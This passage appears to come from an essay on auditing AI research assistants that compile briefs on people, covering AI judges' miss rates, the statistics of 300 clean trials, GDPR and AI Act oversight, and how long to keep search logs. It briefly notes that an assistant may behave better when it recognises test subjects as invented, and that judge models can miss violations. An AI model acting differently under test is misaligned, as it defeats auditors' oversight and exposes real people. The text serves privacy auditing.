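People can't read every log, so an AI judge would do most of the scoring. In the tests above, such judges usually agreed with people about nine times in ten. That rate doesn't show that a judge can catch violations, because if only 2% of briefs contain one, a judge that marks every brief as clean will agree with people 98% of the time.

Auditors should report separately how many violations the judge catches and how many clean briefs it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 briefs contain a violation, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 67 briefs, only 18 of which contain a violation, so auditors who counted every flag as a violation would report a rate of 6.7% when the true rate was 2%.

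Auditors can measure how often the judge model misses violations by adding briefs with known violations, including paraphrases such as "has needed long-term treatment". People should also check a random sample of the briefs that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones would never find what it missed. A second judge model from another company also helps, although two models can miss the same violations. Goel and Gurevych re-scored their results this way and got the same verdict on leaks in 99.8% of scenarios.

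Checking what an assistant collected takes less judgement. Each planted page can contain a detail that appears nowhere else, such as an odd street name, which a text search can then find in the log.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the assistant never reveals a home address in the 300 requests. If its true rate of doing so is *p*, and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a true rate of 1%, that is about 4.9%, so such an assistant would pass about one audit in 20. The auditors can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

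An assistant that reveals a home address in 1% of requests gives out 10,000 addresses per million requests. If one in a hundred of the people who receive them is dangerous, 100 dangerous people learn where someone lives. When a test finds no disclosures, a common shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials, which gives an approximate upper limit on the disclosure rate at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 100 addresses per million therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no disclosures, and ruling out a rate above one per million takes about three million.

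The formula that Guo and colleagues use for their margins of error gives a slightly higher limit, about 1.3%, because it allows for error in both directions. A more serious problem is that the 300 requests concern only 60 people. If the assistant always treats a person the same way whatever the purpose, the audit effectively has only 60 trials, and the limit rises to about 4.9%, or 49,000 per million. Adding invented people therefore helps more than repeating requests about the same ones.

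The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every violation and that the test resembles real use. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the 1% limit becomes about 1.25%. No formula can correct for the second problem, since an assistant may behave better than usual if it recognises that the people are invented, perhaps because their pages all appeared in the same week.

### Who could do the checking

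Developers are in the best position to run large audits. They have the logs, can afford 30,000 trials and can test a model before release. But they also choose the tests and decide what to publish. A developer that sells research to sales teams also has a reason not to examine too closely what its assistant reads.

Outside researchers have no such interest, and the planted pages give them evidence that the developer can't edit. But the researchers may not learn which queries the assistant sent or what it saved unless the product shows this to users. Their results also go out of date quickly, since a developer can change the model or its search tool without telling them.

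Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can order a company to give them information and access to its systems that researchers can't get. A company must also write an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. A single brief probably wouldn't require one, but a product that automatically profiles everyone its customers meet might. The assessment is the company's own prediction, and the regulator often never sees it, so it would be much more useful if it had to include audit results like those above.

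The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, test the models itself. The duties it enforces mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. Okafor's brief is far too small to count as a large-scale risk, though a pattern across millions of briefs might.

Okafor can ask Maya's employer for a copy of the data it holds about him, and it must normally answer within a month. He is the only person who can say immediately that the forum post isn't his. But he has to know whom to ask, and if the post is his, correcting the rest of the brief may mean discussing his illness with a software vendor. He could also run his own name through a profiling tool like the one Chen and colleagues built, which would show what an assistant could find but not what Maya's found.

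Access requests can still help with auditing. Volunteers could agree to let a company's sales team research them, then ask the company for the data it holds on them and compare its answer with the log. If the answer left out the saved notes, the auditors would learn that the right of access doesn't work well for people like Okafor.

### Keeping logs without keeping a file on Okafor

A full log of Maya's search would be worse for Okafor than the brief, because it would contain everything the assistant had sensibly left out. Data protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Trimming the log to the steps behind the findings would protect him, but it would also remove the record of any over-collection, which is what the auditor is looking for.

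Most of the testing should use invented people, because auditors can then keep every query and page for years without harming anyone.

Developers still need some evidence from real use. They could keep full logs for a random sample of one request in a thousand. If a million requests yield 1,000 logs and none contains a violation, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. For the other 999,000 requests, they could keep only statistics without names, such as the share of sales searches that opened a patient forum. The names have to be left out because even the entry "Okafor: patient forum, not used" suggests that he is ill.

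But monthly totals don't show Okafor what happened in his own case. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's top court held that people can ask when and why someone consulted their data, though usually not which employee did. Okafor may wait up to a month for notice of the research, and he then needs time to respond. If the log of Maya's search disappears after a week, her employer may have nothing left to tell him.

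A reasonable compromise is to keep the full log of each real search for about three months, inaccessible to Maya and her colleagues, and open it only for an audit, a complaint or a request from the person it concerns. Anyone who breaks into the system during those months could still read it. The brief in the sales team's folder may outlast the log by years, so it should keep the source of each claim and any doubts about it.
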